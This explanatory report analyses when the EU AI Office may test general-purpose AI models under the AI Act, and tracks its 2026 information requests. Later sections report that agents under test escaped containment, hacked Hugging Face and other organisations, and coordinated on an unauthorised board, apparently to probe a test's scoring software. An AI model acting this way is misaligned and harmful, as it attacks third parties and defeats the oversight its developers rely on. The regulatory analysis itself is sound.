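# Evaluations of general-purpose AI models by the EU AI Office

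## What is the AI Office, and which AI models does it supervise?

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Its mandate comes from the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has had powers to enforce the Act against the companies that develop these models. These powers include testing a model itself, under Article 92, rather than relying on what the developer reports.

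The Office is a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and any reference to it in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission, according to the legal definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Its staff supervise models day to day, while the Commission formally takes the binding decisions. Before an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can alert it to a model that may be dangerous.

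Much of the Act is outside the AI Office's remit. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the Office oversees finished AI products that a company builds on its own model, and those inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates separately. National authorities handle most of the rest. Article 92 evaluations concern the models rather than the products.

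### Models, systems and providers

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It takes in text, images or sound and produces an output, and it becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system, with a chat window and user accounts built around a GPT model. A bank's help desk or a law firm's contract checker may run on the same model. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) compares the most capable models to a jet engine that manufacturers can fit into many different craft, civilian or military. The rules for systems therefore depend on their use, such as credit scoring or education, while the rules for models apply however the model is later used, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains.

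A model is "general-purpose" under the Act if it shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream products. Because this definition is hard to apply to a particular model, the Commission's guidelines add a rough numerical test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, typically takes about this much compute. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, and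 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply whether or not the provider charges money, and wherever it has its headquarters. A model that a company keeps in-house can also count as being on the market. The European Commission's FAQ says this is the case at least when the internal use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or when it affects people's rights.

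Many companies adapt models that others have trained, but they become providers themselves only if they change the model significantly. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a modification as significant if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Few modifications come close to that today. When the original provider keeps developing its own model, the Commission treats all versions built from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training, on very large amounts of data) as one model, even if the provider sells later versions under new names.

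### The systemic-risk class

The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have the potential to significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over an AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

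Most models enter the class because of the amount of compute used to train them. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models, is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies have to reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before a large pre-training run begins. The AI Office can therefore, in principle, know about a model months before anyone can use it.

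The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a provider to contest the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Citing good safety filters will generally not succeed, since the question is whether the model would present systemic risk without them. The stricter duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and contesting the presumption does not suspend them.

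The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the class if it finds that the model matches the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 111* sums them up as an overall assessment of factors such as the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and private users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. A small model with tens of millions of users, or one that works unusually well as an autonomous agent, might qualify this way. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

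The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and must do so when the state of the art requires it. It had not done so by late November 2026, when its online edition of the Act still gave the original figure. This is a weakness in the scheme, because the class is meant to cover models that keep up with the most advanced ones, but a fixed threshold also captures less advanced models as training runs grow. In March 2025 the Commission said that only a handful of companies developed models in this class. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. If the forecast was right, the class now includes models some way behind the frontier, and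 their providers must either accept the stricter duties or argue for each model to be exempted.

### What providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* contains the duties of every provider of a general-purpose AI model. It must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand this to the AI Office on request. It must also:

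- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers are exempt from the documentation duties if they release a model openly, with its weights (the trained parameters) free for anyone to download, use and modify. They still need the copyright policy and the summary, and the exemption does not apply to models in the systemic-risk class.

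Article 55 adds four obligations for providers of models in that class. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. So the Act relies primarily on the provider's own testing, and a test by the AI Office would be an addition to it, partly to check the provider's work.

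### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or when a risk is low enough to accept. Much of that detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with input from about a thousand stakeholders. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55.

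Signatories to the safety and security chapter commit to producing two documents. The Safety and Security Framework covers the whole company and sets out how the provider identifies and measures systemic risks, what level of risk it will accept, and what it will do when a model approaches that level. The Safety and Security Model Report covers a single model. It describes the model, the provider's tests and safeguards, and the provider's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The provider sends this report to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. An evaluator from the Office would so start with specific claims to check, at least where the provider has signed.

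Most of the large Western developers have signed the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the September 2026 list.

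Providers that do not sign the Code still have all the same duties, but they must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. The Commission and the AI Board accept the Code as an adequate means of demonstrating compliance, but signing it does not prove that a provider complies. Only a harmonised standard, a formal European technical standard requested by the Commission, would create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that the Commission had not yet requested any such standard for general-purpose models.

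### What a technical evaluation is

In a technical evaluation, evaluators run a model on chosen tasks under controlled conditions and record what it does, rather than reading the provider's documents about it. Evaluators can have quite different goals.

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might give it a spreadsheet with a hidden error in the formulas and see whether it can find and fix the error. In a similar test for cyber risk, the hidden fault is a security hole in a piece of software, and the model has to break in.

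A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections work. For example, if a provider has trained its chatbot not to explain how to make a poison at home, testers might ask for the recipe directly, then ask again while posing as a novelist who needs a convincing murder scene, and count how often the chatbot provides it.

Testers may also want to know how the model behaves when it has a choice. They could ask it to book a business trip with a limit of €500 when the only available hotel costs €540, and watch whether it stops to ask, overspends, or enters a false price in the expense report. The model can do any of these, and nobody has asked it to cheat.

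A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others. A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request may still have the dangerous knowledge, so someone who wants to measure its full ability would usually prefer to test a version that doesn't refuse.

### When the rules apply

The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and the AI Office said it would regard signatories who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that it left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

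Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline may also cover some newer releases, because the Commission counts everything from one pre-training run as the same model. A version launched under a new name in late 2026 could come from the same pre-training run as a model that was on sale in early 2025, in which case its provider still has until August 2027. The Commission acknowledges this possibility and adds that determining whether a release is a new model may require technical details that the provider has not made public. The AI Office may therefore have to ask a provider about a model's training history before it knows which duties already apply.

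The mildest of the Office's four main powers is to request documents and other information from a provider. It can also evaluate the model if that information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk. It can request measures, such as changes that bring the provider into compliance or reduce a risk. Finally, the Commission can fine the provider up to a share of its worldwide turnover.

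## When may the AI Office test a model itself?

The AI Office may test a model on either of two grounds, set out in points (a) and (b) of the European Commission's *Article 92*. Under point (a), it may evaluate any general-purpose AI model to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered through formal requests is "insufficient". Under point (b), it may evaluate a model classified as having systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

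| | Ground (a) | Ground (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Any general-purpose AI model | Only models with systemic risk |
| For what purpose? | To assess compliance | To investigate systemic risks at EU level |
| Must the Commission request information first? | Yes | No |
| Must the scientific panel send an alert first? | No | No |
| Must the Office consult the AI Board? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it hold a structured dialogue? | No | No |

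Under both grounds the Office "may" evaluate a model, but it does not have to, even if the panel issues an alert or a company that has built a product on the model complains.

The Office can presumably also try out a public chatbot through an ordinary account. Recital 164 of the Act supports this, since it gives the Office general scope to monitor whether providers comply (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). Article 92 matters most when the Office needs something that customers don't get, such as a version of the model without its safety filters.

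### Requests for information

Ground (a) depends on the power to request information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can ask a provider for documentation it must already keep, such as training and testing records, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. This might include raw test logs or a written answer to a question that no existing document covers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, if the panel gives good reasons and needs the information for its tasks.

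A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending the request.

Ground (a) only mentions information gathered under Article 91, so material a provider volunteers probably doesn't count. For example, a company that has signed the Code of Practice sends the Office a Safety and Security Model Report without a formal request. If the Office finds the report insufficient, the wording suggests that the Commission must still send a request before the Office can test under ground (a). This requirement is easy to meet, because the request can be short and the Commission sets the deadline.

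### When is information "insufficient"?

The Act does not define "insufficient", and neither does the chapter on evaluations in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules on access and outside experts. No court has ruled on the word, and commentators have so far offered little help. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, repeats the condition without interpreting it. Article 92 is in Chapter IX of the Act, and the Cambridge Commentary, a scholarly guide to the EU's rules for these models, began with Chapter V, according to LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*.

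A provider that does not answer a request for information could argue that the Commission has gathered no information that could be insufficient, and that the Act already provides a fine for not answering. This argument is weak, because it would let a provider avoid a test by ignoring the request.

An incomplete answer fits the wording even more easily. Article 92 does not require the Commission to ask again before the Office turns to testing, but an evaluation prompted by a missing appendix that the provider could send the next day would be hard to defend.

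In practice, the most important question of interpretation is whether the Office may test a model when a provider's answer is complete but the Office cannot verify it. For example, a provider might report that its model refused 98% of requests for help with writing malware, and include the full results. The Office could not tell from these documents whether the requests were unusually easy to recognise, or whether the provider tested the same version that its customers use.

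Such an answer can arguably be insufficient, for three reasons. Article 91 warns providers against "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information, so the drafters could have reused those words in Article 92, but they chose the broader term "insufficient". Whether information is sufficient also depends on its purpose, which here is to judge compliance. Finally, Recital 164 lists evaluations alongside document requests as ways to investigate possible infringements, without suggesting that the provider must first have answered badly.

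The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, state that providers that do not follow the Code may face more requests for access, because the Office will understand less about how they comply. This reason would apply even if a provider had answered every question correctly.

The main objection to this reading is that the condition may then place almost no limit on the Office. Nobody can fully verify a claim about a model's behaviour from documents, so the Office could declare nearly any answer insufficient. A court might therefore adopt a narrower reading that requires the Office to identify a particular claim on which compliance depends and explain why more documents would not resolve it. This would add little work, because the Commission already has to give reasons when it requests access.

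Finally, a provider may honestly answer that it does not know. If its model is in the systemic-risk class, the provider has a duty to evaluate it, and admitting that it never ran the relevant test may be enough to establish a breach. The information would then be sufficient to assess compliance, though the assessment would go against the provider. If the provider had instead run two well-designed tests and got conflicting results, the Office might need to run its own test to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

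Providers of less advanced models have no general duty to look for dangerous abilities. If one of them doesn't know whether its model could help someone make a toxin, that does not by itself raise a question of compliance. The Office may still suspect that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and belongs in the stricter class. It cannot use ground (b) until the model is in that class, but it could try ground (a), arguing that it is checking whether the provider is already neglecting the stricter duties. This argument seems plausible to the extent that a model's actual capabilities, and not only its training compute, place it in the class. The Commission could also first designate the model as belonging to the class, if it has enough evidence without a test.

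### Investigating systemic risk

Ground (b) does not mention Article 91, and the word "or" separates it from ground (a). The Office therefore doesn't need to show that a provider's information was insufficient, or that the Commission asked for any. The phrase "in particular" makes the panel's alert the leading example of a reason to investigate, so the Office may also act on others, such as a serious incident or a new scientific paper.

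Christoph describes the power more narrowly, as available when information is insufficient or when the panel has sent an alert. He also presents information requests, evaluations and requests for measures as steps designed to escalate in that order. The Office may well follow this sequence, since the Commission's guidelines promise a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". But a provider that received an access request under ground (b) could not defeat it merely by pointing out that no alert had come first.

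The Commission can also evaluate a model before anyone has accused the provider of anything. Its implementing regulation expressly allows it to use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine.

Article 92 does not specify how strong the evidence of a risk must be. The Office may "investigate" systemic risks, which suggests that a reasonable suspicion is enough. It would also make little sense to require proof of a danger before allowing the test that could reveal it. The risk must still be systemic and at EU level. Wrong answers from one shop's chatbot would not qualify, even if the chatbot runs on an advanced model.

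For the most advanced models, the two grounds overlap a great deal. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, so a question about compliance is often also a question about risk. The Office could then rely on ground (b) and avoid arguing about whether the information was sufficient. The meaning of "insufficient" therefore matters most for models outside the systemic-risk class, and for duties that have little to do with systemic risk, such as having a copyright policy.

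### The Board, the dialogue and proportionality

Under either ground, the Office must consult the AI Board before it conducts an evaluation. The member states' representatives who make up the Board can object, but Article 92 does not give them a veto. The article also does not specify how much the Office has to tell them, how long they have to respond, or whether the Office must consult them before it requests access or only before it starts testing. It would be safer to consult them before requesting access. If the Office did not consult them at all, the provider would have a good argument in court, since EU judges can annul a decision for breach of an essential procedural requirement.

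Article 92(7) also allows the Office to hold a structured dialogue before the Commission requests access. The dialogue can cover the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks, and other procedures for reducing those risks. It is separate from the optional dialogue before an information request, although the Office may cover some of the same questions in both. In the guidelines, the Commission says it expects providers to take part actively in such dialogues.

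A dialogue could make an evaluation unnecessary, for example if the provider shows that it has already fixed the fault that worried the Office. It could also help the Office design a better test. But a dialogue takes time and reveals what the Office is interested in. If the Office suspects that a provider will prepare a model for the test, it has some reason to keep the dialogue short or skip it.

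The power is also limited by proportionality, a general principle of EU law that requires a measure to be suitable for its aim and to go no further than necessary. The European Commission's implementing regulation applies this principle by requiring access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Under Recital 164, providers should also have the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on product checks, except where the AI Act gives them more specific ones.

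Proportionality may sometimes require the Commission to request information before it tests a model under ground (b), even though Article 92 does not. If one request would settle a question about a model's risks, the Commission will find it hard to justify weeks of testing. It can more easily justify skipping the request when a danger is urgent or when only a test can show what the model does.

### Models that are not on the market

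Article 92 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not mention whether the provider has released it. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company is using for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity before that point. Providers could therefore argue that the Office has no power to test models they have not yet placed on the market.

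The opposing argument is that duties concerning systemic risk cover the model's whole life cycle. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats this life cycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, and warns that providers outside the Code may receive requests for access to evaluate models throughout it. It would also be odd if the Act could require a provider to notify the Commission of a model before training starts but did not apply to the model until its release.

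Some duties start early, but this does not prove that the Office can test early. The Act might require a provider to manage risks from the beginning of training and leave the Office to check afterwards whether it did. This interpretation fits more easily with the exclusions for research, but it would mean that the Office could not examine a dangerous model when the danger first arose.

The Commission counts everything from one pre-training run as the same model, which narrows the gap. If a company released a chatbot in March and is testing a much stronger version from the same run in October, the Office could presumably request access to the October version. It is less clear whether the Office could request access to a model from a new pre-training run that nobody outside the company has used.

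Such a model may already be in heavy use inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the models companies use internally are often their most capable, and that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, leans towards the view that the Act often covers internal use, but considers the question open.

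One of his arguments relies on recital 97. Under that recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU. If a developer's staff in Dublin use its coding assistant every day, the underlying model might therefore fall within the Act, even if no customer ever uses the assistant.

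There are reasons to doubt this. Recitals can help explain a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 2(1) covers providers that place general-purpose models "on the market" but does not mention models that they put into service. Recital 97 also exempts some purely internal uses, and this exemption would cover very little if using a model in any useful in-house system counted as placing it on the market.

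A company could also invoke Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because another recital distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He explains the distinction by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. Similarly, training a small model to study how deception arises would count as scientific research, but using a model to speed up training of the next product would not.

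The analogy is imperfect. Pistillo himself points out that CERN's particle collider is an enormous scientific project, and that a discovery made purely for science can end up in the next commercial model. A company might also use the same model for both kinds of research on the same day. Since Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the sole purpose, mixed use should make the exemption harder to claim.

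The Commission may soon have to take a position on some of these questions. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that, despite the exemptions for research, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopts that argument, it will rely on the life-cycle view, and a company that disagrees can ask the EU courts to decide.

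### How the power entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 predated the public launch of the first generative AI tools and had no specific requirements for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament, which had to agree on the law, then added different kinds of rules. A Council negotiating document shows that the member states wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Parliament preferred separate requirements for "foundation models", a common name at the time for large models that others can build on.

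In autumn 2023 Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed tiered rules, with stricter ones for more powerful models. Germany, France and Italy resisted this in November under pressure from their own AI companies, and argued for self-regulation through a code of conduct, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that negotiators made no progress on the issue at a technical meeting on 27 November, nine days before the next round of political talks.

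The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It created the category of systemic risk and drew on the Commission's and Spain's proposals, as well as on the EU's laws for large online platforms, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. Bird & Bird's *EU reaches deal on the AI Act* lists the tiered approach among the items that were new in the final stage. Ground (b) applies only to the class of models that the deal created, so its present form must date from this late phase. The hurry may help explain why nobody defined "insufficient", although that is a guess.

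### Two invented cases

Velora, an imaginary company in Tallinn, sells access to a language model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The company tells its business customers that the model summarises text equally well in all 24 official EU languages. One customer uses the model to summarise letters between doctors and finds that the Polish summaries sometimes leave out the word "not". The customer complains to the AI Office.

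The model is general-purpose and on the market, but it is below the threshold for systemic risk and the Commission has not designated it as a systemic-risk model, so only ground (a) is available. The duty to be assessed is Velora's obligation to tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The Commission requests the test results for each language, and Velora sends good scores for all 24. But the tests used only short news articles, and when the Commission asks about longer documents, Velora replies that it has no results.

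This information is probably insufficient even on a strict reading. Velora has made a specific claim to its customers, its documents cannot show whether the claim is true, and it has nothing more to send. The Office may therefore test the model after consulting the Board. It could first hold a dialogue with Velora, and if Velora agreed to correct its documentation, a test would be much harder to justify. If the Office does test the model, ordinary access through Velora's API should be enough, and a demand for the model's weights would look excessive.

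If Velora had told its customers from the start that it had tested the model only on short articles, the Office would have less to investigate. The model would still be just as bad at summarising Polish medical letters, but the documentation might well be adequate.

The second company, Corvane, is also invented. Its model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is on sale throughout the EU, so it falls in the systemic-risk class. Corvane has signed the Code and concluded in its Model Report that the model cannot break into industrial control software without an expert's help. Two university researchers then report in a paper that the model took over a copy of the software that runs water utilities in nine EU countries, using tools they wrote in a weekend.

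The Office can use ground (b) even though the scientific panel has sent no alert and the Commission has requested no information, because the model is in the class and an attack on water supplies in nine countries is a plausible systemic risk at EU level. The Office still has to consult the Board. It might hold a brief dialogue to find out which tools Corvane used in its own tests, or skip the dialogue because the paper is already public and others could copy the method.

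Proportionality would not be a serious obstacle to testing the model's hacking ability. The Office could learn from more documents why Corvane's tests missed the problem, but not how reliably the current model carries out the attack. The Commission would have more trouble defending a request for access to everything Corvane had ever trained. The Office could also decide not to test, for instance if Corvane had already withdrawn the model.

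Corvane may also have a stronger model it has not released. If this model comes from the same pre-training run, the Commission can treat it as part of the model already on sale and request access to it. If it comes from a new run and only a research team in Canada is using it, Corvane could refuse, citing the exclusion for research done before a model is placed on the market. The Commission would then have to choose between a court case it might lose and a test limited to the released model.

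## What has the AI Office asked providers so far, and could it lead to testing?

Between August and November 2026, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, followed by a second set of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. By 6 December the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, though it may already have grounds for one. The second set of questions concerns AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own), some of which attacked real organisations during tests.

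### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called this an unprecedented security incident, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

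METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

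On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had also entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests of hacking ability. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner, Irregular, had set up the environment wrongly, giving Claude real internet access in what should have been a simulation. Anthropic said the attacks used fairly simple techniques. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dated the earliest faulty test to April.

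Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public (Foo, 2026). The companies had also promised more details. One official added, in remarks carried by Euronext, that the Commission would consider whether to "follow up more formally". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post. The officials were better placed to know what the companies had told the Commission, although members of Parliament might not have been told about a private briefing.

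At that point the AI Office could not yet compel anyone to answer.

### The first requests

The Office most likely first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to providers. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, so he has probably seen one of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

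The AI Office has sent providers two sets of requests. In the first, it asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, evaluations by independent outsiders, and how they monitor their models once they are on the market. The second set went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Office asked them for the summary and an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law.

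Mondaq reports that the second set, on copyright, alone covered more than 30 companies. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the first set covered about 10 companies and the second about 20. Her figures fit the spokesman's statement better, because his total was for both subjects, so the copyright set was probably smaller than Mondaq suggests.

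The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen told dpa (2026) that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, and krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* adds Google. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. So a request is weak evidence that the Office suspects a company of anything, and a company that received none may still be under close supervision.

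The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how an external evaluation should work. Virkkunen said that models had become so advanced that assessing them required a high level of expertise and enough time. The guidance is the part of the request most relevant to Article 92. If a company's outside testers had only a few days, or could test only a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, the Office would have a specific reason to doubt their results and perhaps to run its own tests.

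Virkkunen said that all the companies had replied by early November and that the Office was analysing their answers, in an interview reported in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

### Could a company have ignored them?

The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could make them sound optional. Mondaq explains that the Office can ask about some of the AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model, by simple request or by formal decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request about one of these systems, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply.

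For general-purpose models, by contrast, Article 91 does not distinguish voluntary requests from binding ones. Mondaq says a provider that ignores a request risks the same fine as one that gives a misleading answer, up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A provider of such a model would therefore have been unwise to assume from the title that the request was voluntary.

The wording was still unfortunate, because a company that had not replied could have argued that the Office misled it. Every company replied, so nobody has had to test this argument.

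Mätzler also thinks the requests were less simple than their title suggests. He writes that supervision had been very cooperative until August. The AI Office now assumed in its questions that providers had already worked out whether their models were in the systemic-risk class, written their documentation and chosen a way to comply. Providers with models in that class had to answer further questions about Article 55.

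### The second request to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. According to the European Commission, they discussed loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop more capable successors. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Virkkunen mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. The incidents' targets included European websites.

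Five days later, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said the Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that these requests concerned the hacking incidents, and that the Office had sent them because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg later wrote that the Commission had approached both companies in October, which made it look as if the Office had sent a new request that month.

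However, the subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those of the August requests. In Lisbon in November, she described only the August requests and a set of more specific questions that the Office had sent to OpenAI and Anthropic "last Friday", which Diário de Notícias dates to 6 November. KultureGeek also counts two requests to each company. The Office therefore probably sent each company two requests, one in August and one on 6 November, although it may have had informal contact with them in October.

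The panel contributed questions to the second request, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the two companies:

- about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and which models were responsible
- whether any of the incidents had affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

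According to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Office needed to ask again because the Commission still lacked a full picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that this was not limited to OpenAI and Anthropic.

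Her remark does not necessarily contradict what officials said in July, because they were talking about two disclosures and more cases came to light afterwards. It also does not prove that either company broke its duty to report serious incidents. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, although failing to notice could be a sign of poor monitoring.

It is unclear why only OpenAI and Anthropic received the second request. They were responsible for the best-known cases, but the Commission knew of incidents at other companies.

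### Formal proceedings, according to unnamed sources

OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of the month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

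The spokesperson's answer is compatible with the report, since the Commission could have been planning proceedings while it read the replies. But the plan was reported by anonymous sources and could change. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the newest account, from 6 December, still says only that proceedings might begin that month. Earlier headlines about an EU "investigation", including Punto Informatico's in October, referred to the requests for information.

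Formal proceedings could end in a fine, but the Office can test a model with or without them.

### Does the Act cover what happened in a test?

Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The disagreement stems from the Act's exemptions for research and testing. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, said the law does not make clear how to treat incidents during development, according to VietnamPlus' *OpenAI và Anthropic phải giải trình về sự cố an ninh mạng*.

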